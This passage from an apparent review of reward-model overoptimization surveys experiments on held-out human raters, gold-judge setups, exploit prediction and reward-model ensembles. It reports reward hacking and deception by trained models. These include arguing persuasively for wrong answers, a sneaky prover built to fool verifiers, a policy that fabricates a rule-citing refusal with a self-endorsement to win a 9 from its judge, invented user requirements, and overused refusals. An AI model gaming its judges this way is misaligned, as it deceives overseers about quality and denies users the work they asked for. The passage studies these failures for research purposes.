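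The review repaired only one of the three setups, the one with the general reward model, and didn't repeat the human study. Each run took eight large processors about three days, and the team could run only one at a time. They also found that, in the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the programming result.

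In a reply included in a version of the review on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues say that they built the flaws into the reward models on purpose, to simulate flawed supervision, and that they never prompted for deception or explicitly rewarded it. They left the story out of the reward model's input because real people with limited time can't check a long article either. They also say that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They accept that people may draw the line between intended and unintended deception differently.

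The argument about limited time has some merit, since a rushed judge does resemble a reward model that has seen little of the text. But it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the story. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing story, although it presents its training as standard practice. In the earlier experiment that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, the judges also had help that the reward models lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations.

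The review weakens the claim about ordinary RLHF more than the evidence about new judges. The missing text helps explain why the model learned to argue convincingly for wrong answers, but people who judged those arguments with the full passage available still approved many more of the wrong ones. An exploit learned from some people's judgments can therefore work on others, and an outside panel's approval can rise with no gain in correctness. It is still unclear how often normal training produces such an exploit, since a model that can read the whole story can earn a high score more easily by giving the right answer.

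### Steering choices toward a target

Psychologists have run a similar test without language models. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices toward a target, and tested the adversary on new people. The network corresponds to a reward model because it stands in for human behavior during the adversary's training, and the new people correspond to held-out raters.

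In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two squares and learned after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The adversary set in advance which squares would carry a reward on each trial. It was meant to make people prefer one of the squares, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it couldn't simply reward the target square more often. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on published data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

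The new people chose the target square 70% of the time, and the network the adversary had trained on chose it 76.4% of the time. With no preference, the rate would have been 50%. The adversary therefore shifted choices by 20 points in new people and 26.4 points in the network, a ratio of about 0.76. This resembles a transfer fraction, but its denominator comes from a model of people rather than from actual people. Errors in the network could explain some of the drop, and Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of subjects may also have contributed.

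The adversary rewarded the target square early on, until a person had settled on it, and then used up the other square's rewards on trials when that person was unlikely to choose that square. If someone tended to return to the target after an unrewarded choice of the other square, the adversary placed the other square's reward on the next trial, where the person would miss it. These simple tactics exploit common ways of learning from reward, so it isn't surprising that they worked on people the network had never learned from.

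A comparison with artificial learners shows how much it matters that new subjects resemble the old ones. The researchers repeated the procedure with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. An adversary trained on a model of Q-learners steered real Q-learners to the target 73.4% of the time, almost the same as its 73.8% against the model. But the adversary trained for humans reached only 55.2% against Q-learners, and the one trained for Q-learners reached only 58.1% against the network that imitated humans. Each kept between a fifth and about a third of its effect. An exploit can thus be specific to one kind of decision-maker, and a check with a different kind would then reveal it. Two pools of human raters, however, are unlikely to differ as much as people and Q-learning do.

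The second task asked people to press a key for a frequent signal and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the signals, and the order didn't depend on what the person did. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on data from 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 new ones. The new participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The increase is modest, but it shows that a fixed sequence can cause more errors in people the system has no data on.

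In the third task, a person repeatedly decided how much money to entrust to a partner, who received three times that amount and chose how much to return. The adversary played the partner. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from new people than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, trained to equalize final earnings, produced a smaller gap between the two players. Both versions did slightly worse with people than they had in simulation.

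Dezfouli and colleagues also describe how an exploit could fail to transfer. The adversary may push the network into situations that the original subjects never encountered, where it predicts people's behavior poorly. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore kept their networks small and used cross-validation to decide how long to train them. This is good practice, but it may aid exploitation instead of preventing it, because a network that predicts people in general more accurately is probably also a better guide to exploits that work on them.

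Averages can hide large differences between people. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed behavior in the first two tasks using smaller, more interpretable networks. It classed 36% of subjects as resistant, and these people had been close to indifferent between the options before the manipulation. Across subjects, behavior before the manipulation correlated with susceptibility at −0.60. If the paper measured susceptibility as a change from that starting point, however, noise alone would produce some of this correlation, because people with an unusually low first measurement tend to score higher on the next.

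If 36% of raters resist an exploit, a random panel of 20 people would contain about 7 resistant members on average, but anywhere from 3 to 11 would not be unusual. Two panels this small, drawn from the same pool, could then report quite different gains for the same system. The problem is worse if a system can recognize susceptible people and misbehave only with them.

### Persuasion trained on some people and tested on others

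The largest experiment of this kind tested political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked with an AI model that was trying to persuade them on a political issue, and rated their agreement with the model's position on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion between these participants and a control group.

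A reward model trained on 56,283 conversations from the first study predicted how much a reply would change a person's mind. In the later studies, the AI wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-*n* selection with a reward model trained on one set of participants and tested on another, although both sets came from the same recruitment website, Prolific.

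The method worked on the new participants, but how well depended on the model. With two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, it increased the effect by 2.32 points on average. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. With more extensively trained commercial models, the change was −0.08 points in the second study, indistinguishable from zero, and +0.80 in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models write more uniform replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose from. A reward model could therefore generalize to new people and still produce only a small gain, if there was little to gain from selecting among replies.

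Imitation transferred less well. The researchers also trained the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, but this added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The optimizer's curse may be part of the reason. Each conversation involved one participant, so the most successful ones probably include many in which that person was unusually easy to persuade or happened to answer the second survey differently. A model trained to imitate these conversations therefore copies some that succeeded by luck, whereas the reward model was more likely to average out the luck.

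Personal information made little difference to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained some reward models on this information along with demographic details. Across all methods, personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Much of what persuaded one participant therefore seems to persuade others too, and held-out raters are least useful when that happens. People may still differ in ways that these details don't capture.

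The researchers checked the models' factual claims with an AI that could search the web, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Selection by the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points in the open models that became 2.32 points more persuasive. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.89 points with no clear gain in persuasion. A panel that reported only how much its opinions changed would have favored the reward model and missed the drop in accuracy.

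The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but persuasion didn't increase. Selection had favored replies with more factual claims, and conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive. Accuracy apparently fell as a side effect. This differs from the reading task, where the model had to defend a wrong answer. But in both cases, new people rewarded the system for output that wasn't more accurate.

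### Exploits found without human judgments

A system can also find an exploit by training against another AI model, without human judgments of its outputs. Whether the exploit works on people depends on how closely that model's mistakes resemble theirs. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a "sneaky" model to write convincing but subtly incorrect solutions that a second model, the verifier, would accept. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the sneaky model's flaws became smaller and more localized. Human contractors working under a time limit also found these flaws harder to spot. The result shows that mistakes selected to get past an AI judge can also get past people. It doesn't show that deception arises by accident, because the training deliberately rewarded it.

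Image recognition provides a weaker case. Tiny changes to a photograph's pixels can make a neural network misclassify it, although people see nothing unusual. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same image, with no time limit. In an example from Google DeepMind (2024), both pictures show a vase, but a network classifies one as a cat and the other as a truck, and participants are asked which looks more like a cat. Participants typically felt that they were choosing at random, but across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, they chose the image that the network favored about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

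The effect on people was real but tiny, whereas the same changes made the network misclassify the images with high confidence. In two of the three experiments, people also had to choose between pictures that didn't look like the target at all. If they had simply been asked to name the object, they would almost always have said "vase", so human viewers would be an excellent check on this exploit.

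Researchers dispute how much human and machine vision overlap. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed an earlier study of images that look meaningless to people but that networks classify with confidence. The study had reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. But in one of its experiments, participants choosing among 48 labels matched the network on only about 10% of images, compared with 2% for random guessing. None of the 335 participants in that experiment and its repetition agreed with the network on at least half of the images.

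Dujmović and colleagues then ran a version with four labels per image. When three labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When those three labels also fitted the image's obvious features, such as color or shape, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Participants had apparently been making educated guesses. Results on whether an exploit transfers to people can therefore vary widely depending on which alternatives researchers offer, and on whether they count the people affected or measure how strongly each person was affected.

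## Experiments with split data and substitute judges

Tracking how quality changes during training takes a lot of work with new raters, because they have to judge new responses at every checkpoint. For a margin of error of 3 percentage points, a developer needs about 105 raters who judge 20 pairs each. For 20 checkpoints, that comes to 42,000 judgments, or 700 hours of work at a minute per judgment. Researchers therefore often use models instead of people. Some train an extra reward model on human data that wasn't used to train the main one, and use it as the check. Others treat one large AI model as the ground truth and measure everything against it.

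Experiments that use either shortcut can show how far a reward model departs from the human judgments it learned to predict, but not whether those judgments were right. An extra reward model can only reproduce what it learned from its own human comparisons, including the raters' mistakes. A gold judge's scores count as true quality by definition, so the experiment can't measure any difference between what people approve of and what is good.

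### Two reward models from one dataset

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe having crowdworkers compare snapshots of a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Those comparisons were slow and costly to collect, so the researchers also tried a cheaper check. They split about 140,000 human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies to score well on the "train" reward model and used the "test" reward model only to score the results. Lambert uses this experiment to illustrate overoptimization.

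The two scores were close at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the train reward model gave the policy a higher average score than the test reward model did. The same thing happened with policies of various sizes.

Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest one. Larger test reward models also distinguished more sharply between good and bad policies. This makes gains harder to compare, since a gain may look small on a small test reward model only because that model's scores are less spread out. Bai and colleagues shifted all the scores to a common average, which doesn't correct for a difference in spread, so only reward models of the same size give a reasonably clean comparison.

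The researchers split the comparisons in half but don't mention separating the people who made them. Roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data when the researchers chose whom to keep working with. If that share held for all 140,000 comparisons, those 20 made an average of about 5,600 each, and a random split would put about 2,800 of each person's comparisons in each half. The experiment therefore probably held out judgments rather than people, so the gap between the two scores is weak evidence about the crowdworkers' stable tastes.

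Bai and colleagues mention that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. If that preference is common in both halves of the data, the split would miss it, because a policy that invents links would gain on both reward models. The researchers call the experiment inconclusive because the two reward models may fail in the same places.

The policies also had little room to exploit feedback, because in this experiment they could write at most 32 tokens per response, or about 24 words, compared with 128 tokens in the rest of the project. It is hard to pad an answer or build a misleading argument in 24 words, so longer responses might have produced a larger gap, or more exploits that both reward models rewarded.

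Splitting the existing comparisons by person would require only a record of who made each one. But a few people made most of the comparisons, so each half would rely heavily on about ten of them, and the result could change considerably depending on which ten were in each half.

### A gold judge in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced the raters entirely with a gold judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the response it scored higher was labeled as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then used the smaller models' scores for best-of-*n* selection or reinforcement learning and tracked the gold judge's score.

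Because the gold judge both supplied the labels and checked the results, the experiment corresponds to asking the training raters to judge the new responses. It has no equivalent of a new rater with different tastes, so the gap between the two scores comes entirely from errors in the smaller reward model.

Two formulas describe how the gold score changes:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

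$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, for best-of-*n* selection in the first formula and reinforcement learning in the second. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first. Gao and colleagues attribute the proxy score's faster rise to regressional Goodhart. β sets how quickly the benefit wears off. They attribute this mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy starts producing outputs on which the reward model is unreliable. Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, while α for reinforcement learning hardly depended on reward model size.

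The best-of-*n* curve peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero, so the distance at the peak is α/2β and the gain there is α²/4β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at a distance of 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, and the gain is 1. For best-of-*n* selection the KL divergence equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so a divergence of 4 corresponds to about 147 responses. The table follows this curve and assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.25 per unit of distance, though in the experiments the rise was only roughly linear.

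| Responses (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold gain as a share of proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 64% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.69 | 0.90 | 53% |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.04 | 0.95 | 31% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.95 | 0.66 | 17% |

Sampling 16 responses gives 90% of the best possible gain. In the simple model of ratings, the share in the last column stayed the same however many responses the developer sampled. Here it starts at 80% and falls steadily, reaching exactly half its starting value when the gain peaks. The share halves at the peak for any α and β as long as the proxy score rises linearly, so a developer could take the halving as a sign to stop.

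For reinforcement learning, the peak comes where log *d* equals α/β − 1, and the gain there is β*d*. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the distance is 2.72 and the gain is 1.36. The formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but it fitted the data better than the alternatives the researchers tried. The evidence for the best-of-*n* formula is stronger, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data for up to 1,000 responses and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

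They also used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the value of fresh feedback. A developer who covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, training a new reward model at each stage, raises the final gold score by β*d* log *k* if the coefficients stay the same. In the example, four stages would add 1.88 to the gain of 1.36. The fresh labels repair only the damage that β describes, not the part due to α, and they can't remove errors in the labels themselves.

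Even the gold judge made mistakes. One riddle in the paper's appendix asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The response selected from 10 samples was the correct answer, "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. The one selected from 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The one selected from 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, so the experiment counts it as an improvement on the correct answer.

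### How much data a check costs

A developer who keeps some comparisons out of training has fewer to train on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide a way to estimate how much is lost. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a gold judge with 70 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-*n* selection to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, a total of more than a million responses and far more than people could have judged.

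For each reward model, the researchers recorded the highest gold gain at any *n*, which is the gain a developer would get by knowing exactly when to stop. This gain grew in proportion to the square root of log *M*, plus a constant, where *M* is the number of comparisons. The fit was close for all three sizes of reward model, and only slightly looser when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

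Because growth is this slow, later comparisons add little. By this formula, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000 or so. A developer with 300,000 comparisons who held out a fifth of them would lose only about 3% of that improvement. Plain log *M* fitted almost as well in some tests and gives a similar loss, about 4%.

The estimated harm from holding out data is small, but the estimate is for comparisons from a single consistent source. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences, and removing people could do more harm than removing the same number of comparisons at random, because the remaining raters' individual tastes would have more influence. They also did not train a policy, but they tested an idealized version of reinforcement learning by reweighting the sampled responses.

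The theory behind the formula also implies a limit on how far optimization can usefully go. It assumes that quality is normally distributed, and the gain is then at most proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence or roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit on real improvement, though the proxy score may keep rising.

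### A held-out judge that approved the exploit

The gold judge revealed the problem in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with newer models, but in some runs the gold judge gave the exploit high scores.

Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. Some gave a score directly, while others reasoned first, having learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three small language models against each kind of judge for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the resulting models on 1,000 new prompts.

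Policies trained against judges without reasoning soon earned top scores from those judges, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the decline, though the larger judge delayed it. With reasoning judges based on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the gold scores climbed too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

The researchers found out why by reading the responses. In one example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy writes a refusal, stating that platform rules forbid it to write essays. It then prints a line announcing the end of the response, a note that the refusal was correct and well explained, and a quotation of the supposed rules, which forbid personal development plans and texts of 350 words. The policy had made all this up, and the gold judge gave the response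 a 9.

Liu and colleagues had already written warnings against such tricks into the gold judge's instructions. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this particular trick, but the trick still worked.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the trained policy, which started as Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on creative writing against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the policies trained from the two other language models did less well on the benchmark.

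A policy trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers did well on both creative writing (90.8%) and hard prompts (86.2%). It invented requirements, added them to the user's request, and met them in its own answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and to mark the other answer down for ignoring them.

A developer would have had trouble predicting any of these results from the training judges' agreement with the gold judge. The table shows that agreement on ordinary responses, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect.

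| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to imitate | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to imitate | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
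| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level, through the exploit |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The 4B reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet their policies received opposite verdicts from the gold judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for a high gold score. A judge that imitates this reasoning probably also picks up the gold judge's weaknesses, so an exploit learned against one works on the other. The other judges had different weaknesses, and exploits of those did not work on the gold judge. In the terms used for human raters, imitation turned individual errors into a shared error, so the policy's higher score carried over to the gold judge without any rise in quality.

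GPT-4.1 is a more independent check than the gold judge, but OpenAI made both, so they may share weaknesses. Both date from 2025, and this trick may not work on newer judges. Liu and colleagues recommend defenses such as training judges on adversarial examples or combining several judges and prompts.

They didn't show the responses to a panel of people. Anyone who had asked for 350 words would have noticed they were missing, so held-out people would have been a far better check here than a held-out model. But refusal can be an easy way to get a high score even when people supply the training data. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies answered any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Their crowdworkers' comparisons had made refusal a safe answer to harmful requests, and the policies overused it.

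### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge can have many flaws, so it would help to know in advance which ones training will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a simple way to predict this. A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces the exploit and the judge then rewards it. The paper therefore multiplies how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and calls the product the pattern's exposure.

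The experiments used mathematics problems on which a judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. Some judges accept responses that contain no answer, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. The policy wrote 256 responses at each training step. If it produces a pattern 4% of the time and the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time, the pattern receives about six rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time receives fewer than one if the policy produces it only 0.3% of the time. In the main experiments, no pattern with fewer than 1.9 expected rewards per step became common.

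Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten more runs and were right in nine. In four of those runs, they blocked one pattern by rule. The policy still learned to exploit another pattern each time, and blocking the pattern that had originally taken hold delayed the next exploit by only 10 or 20 steps.

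All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method rewards each response relative to other responses to the same problem, and on a hard problem an accepted exploit may be the only response that earns any reward.

The evidence is narrow. It comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics only. The researchers also had to plant the patterns during an earlier stage of training because the policy almost never produced them by itself. Of 174,760 ordinary responses, only 19 fit any of the 14 patterns studied.

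Their survey of judges is also useful for choosing a held-out judge. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems. The much smaller xVerify-0.5B-I accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, while the much larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the brace on about 85%. If a policy had learned this exploit from R1-Distill-Verifier, xVerify would have caught it almost every time, and Qwen3.6 would have approved it more often than R1-Distill-Verifier did. General accuracy was a poor guide here too. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate overall than the older model it was built from, but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the older model in only one.

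The same calculation could work with human raters. Suppose a starting model gives a confident wrong answer 5% of the time, and raters approve 60% of these. It invents a statistic 0.2% of the time, and raters approve half of those. Approved confident wrong answers would be 30 times as common as approved invented statistics, so training would probably amplify the confident wrong answers first. Whether held-out raters would notice depends on how often they approve the same answers. A developer could measure this before training by showing both groups of raters a sample with known errors.

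### What model judges can say about people

A gain is better supported if an independent judge also finds it, not just the judge used for selection. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, tested this on pairs of climate change messages that AI models had written for different audiences, such as men and women or younger and older people. One model rewrote messages to make the two versions more alike in tone and framing. Another, the selection judge, accepted a rewrite only if it reduced the difference. A third model, Gemma, rated the final pairs after taking no part in the rewriting or selection.

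In the basic version of the method, Gemma's scores confirmed an improvement on three of four measures and were inconclusive on the fourth. Scores from another judge, Olmo, confirmed an improvement on all four. The improvements were tiny, between about 0.01 and 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Gemma and Olmo still disagreed about individual pairs. They gave the same rating between 25% and 69% of the time, depending on the question, and Olmo's average ratings were up to 0.78 points higher. A constant difference cancels out when the same judge rates both the original and the rewritten pair, so Islam relies only on such comparisons and warns against comparing scores from different judges. The warning also applies to transfer fractions, because a judge that spreads its scores more widely will show a larger gain for the same change.

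The independent judges were most useful when the target itself was wrong. Islam also tried edits that reduced the difference as measured by a formula based on word lists. The simplest of these cut the measured difference by more than half, but the selection judge, Gemma and Olmo all rated the messages as less alike in framing than before. These ratings showed that the formula was a bad target without the need for new raters.

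It is less clear whether readers would have agreed with the judges. In an exploratory check, one person rated 160 pairs, and their ratings correlated with the models' at only 0.21 to 0.35. With a single rater, the study can't show whether the models or the person were unusual.

Developers can try to solve this by tuning a judge until it matches people, but then the match becomes a target too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this failure in a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. An automatic optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. In an early version, it replaced the whole grading guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for every missing value. Most human ratings were closer to 3 than to the judge's original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92,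 and the system adopted the empty guide as its best version.

A judge's close match with a benchmark's labels can be weaker evidence than it seems. In Wahi's code benchmark, senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 code directories. A strong model rated the other 39, after being tuned to within an average of 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings. That gap was measured on the same 15 directories used for the tuning, so it may well be larger on the rest. A judge that matches the full set of labels is therefore mostly matching another model. On the 15 directories alone, the margin of error for a rate of exact agreement could be as much as 25 percentage points.

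A substitute judge is therefore more informative when it rejects a gain than when it confirms one. If the training judge's score keeps rising while an independent judge's score falls, the policy has probably learned something peculiar to the training judge, and a developer can check for this at every checkpoint with little effort. If both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that both judges share. The substitute judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses doesn't settle which happened, because training changes the responses. People have to read what the trained system writes, though a small sample may be enough. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of their policy's responses by hand and found the invented refusal throughout.

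## Tests of ensembles and early stopping

Developers can use extra judges to prevent exploitation as well as detect it. They can score responses with several reward models, stop training before quality falls, or collect new ratings where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with AI judges in place of people.

### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble gives each response several scores, and training needs a single number. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. Mean scoring takes the average. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

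$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{var}_i\big(R_i(x,y)\big)$$

Here *k* is the number of reward models, *R_i* is the score from model *i*, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 0.25, the three rules can pick three different responses:

| Response | Scores from three models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 3 | **7** | 3 | 5 |
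| B | 7, 7, 4 | 6 | 4 | **5.5** |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | **5** | 5 |

Mean scoring picks response A, although one of the three models rates it poorly. If the other two overrate it, the policy will learn to exploit their mistake. Worst-case scoring prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, but it also rejects good responses that a single model underrates.

None of the rules helps when every model makes the same mistake. If all three overrated C by 4 points, C would score 9 from each and win under every rule.

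### Ensembles trained on the same labels

Coste and colleagues tested the rules using Gao and colleagues' design, in which a gold judge replaces the raters. Their gold judge, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples.

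In best-of-*n* selection from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than those of the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined when the ensemble used mean scoring, but not when it used either of the other two rules.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the policy's final gold score. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training under mean scoring, but only about 20% under uncertainty weighting. Mean scoring doesn't penalize disagreement, so the policy apparently drifted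 toward responses that only some of the models overrated.

Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less compute, in which three scoring layers share the rest of one reward model. This version also reduced the decline in gold score that a single reward model produced.

These results show that an ensemble can remove errors that arise when a reward model learns from limited or noisy data, but not that it can remove errors in human judgment. The reversed labels were random, so they contained no consistent bias for a policy to exploit.

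### Which errors the models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and got less encouraging results. They studied three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation helpfully, and writing summaries that stick to the facts in an article. For the third task, the reward models learned from labeled examples of factual consistency instead of preferences. For each of three model sizes, the researchers pretrained five language models, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

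The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, but their scores differed much more on responses that optimization had selected. In the first two tasks, when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

The researchers then compared ensembles of five models that shared their pretraining with ensembles of five that didn't. For Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, best-of-*n* selection beat the starting policy at these rates, according to a still larger reward model:

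| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the difference by noting that many reward models fit the preference data equally well. These models score familiar responses similarly but diverge on unfamiliar ones. How a model scores unfamiliar responses depends heavily on what it learned in pretraining, so models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes, and changing the fine-tuning seed has little effect.

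Correlated errors limit an ensemble just as correlated judgments limit a panel of raters. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error by only 16%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 20%. With a correlation of 0.4, five models reduce it by 48%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the policy. As an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that would be best for the models' average score, including any bias they share.

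Even the models with different pretraining had such biases. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against those ensembles, the share of conversational replies written as lists rose to about 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. The factual summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. Combining the scores didn't help because every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

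The raters' choices explain only part of this. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences. But in the conversation data, lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies. The reward models all seem to have generalized in the same wrong direction. New human raters might catch such an error because it doesn't come directly from human judgment, but the study evaluated its policies only with AI judges.

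Ramé and colleagues (2024) instead averaged the weights of several reward models and used the result as one model. Scoring a response then takes no more compute than with a single reward model. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this work used only models that differed in fine-tuning, which are the least diverse kind.

Disagreement between models is also an imperfect sign of error. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts and compared their average prediction with the verdict of an AI judge, which they treated as the truth. The prediction was right on 92.0% of the comparisons where the five models agreed most and 59.4% of those where they agreed least. But the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement contained only about a sixth of the errors, so a developer who had people check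 only those would miss most errors.

### Ensembles built from different groups of raters

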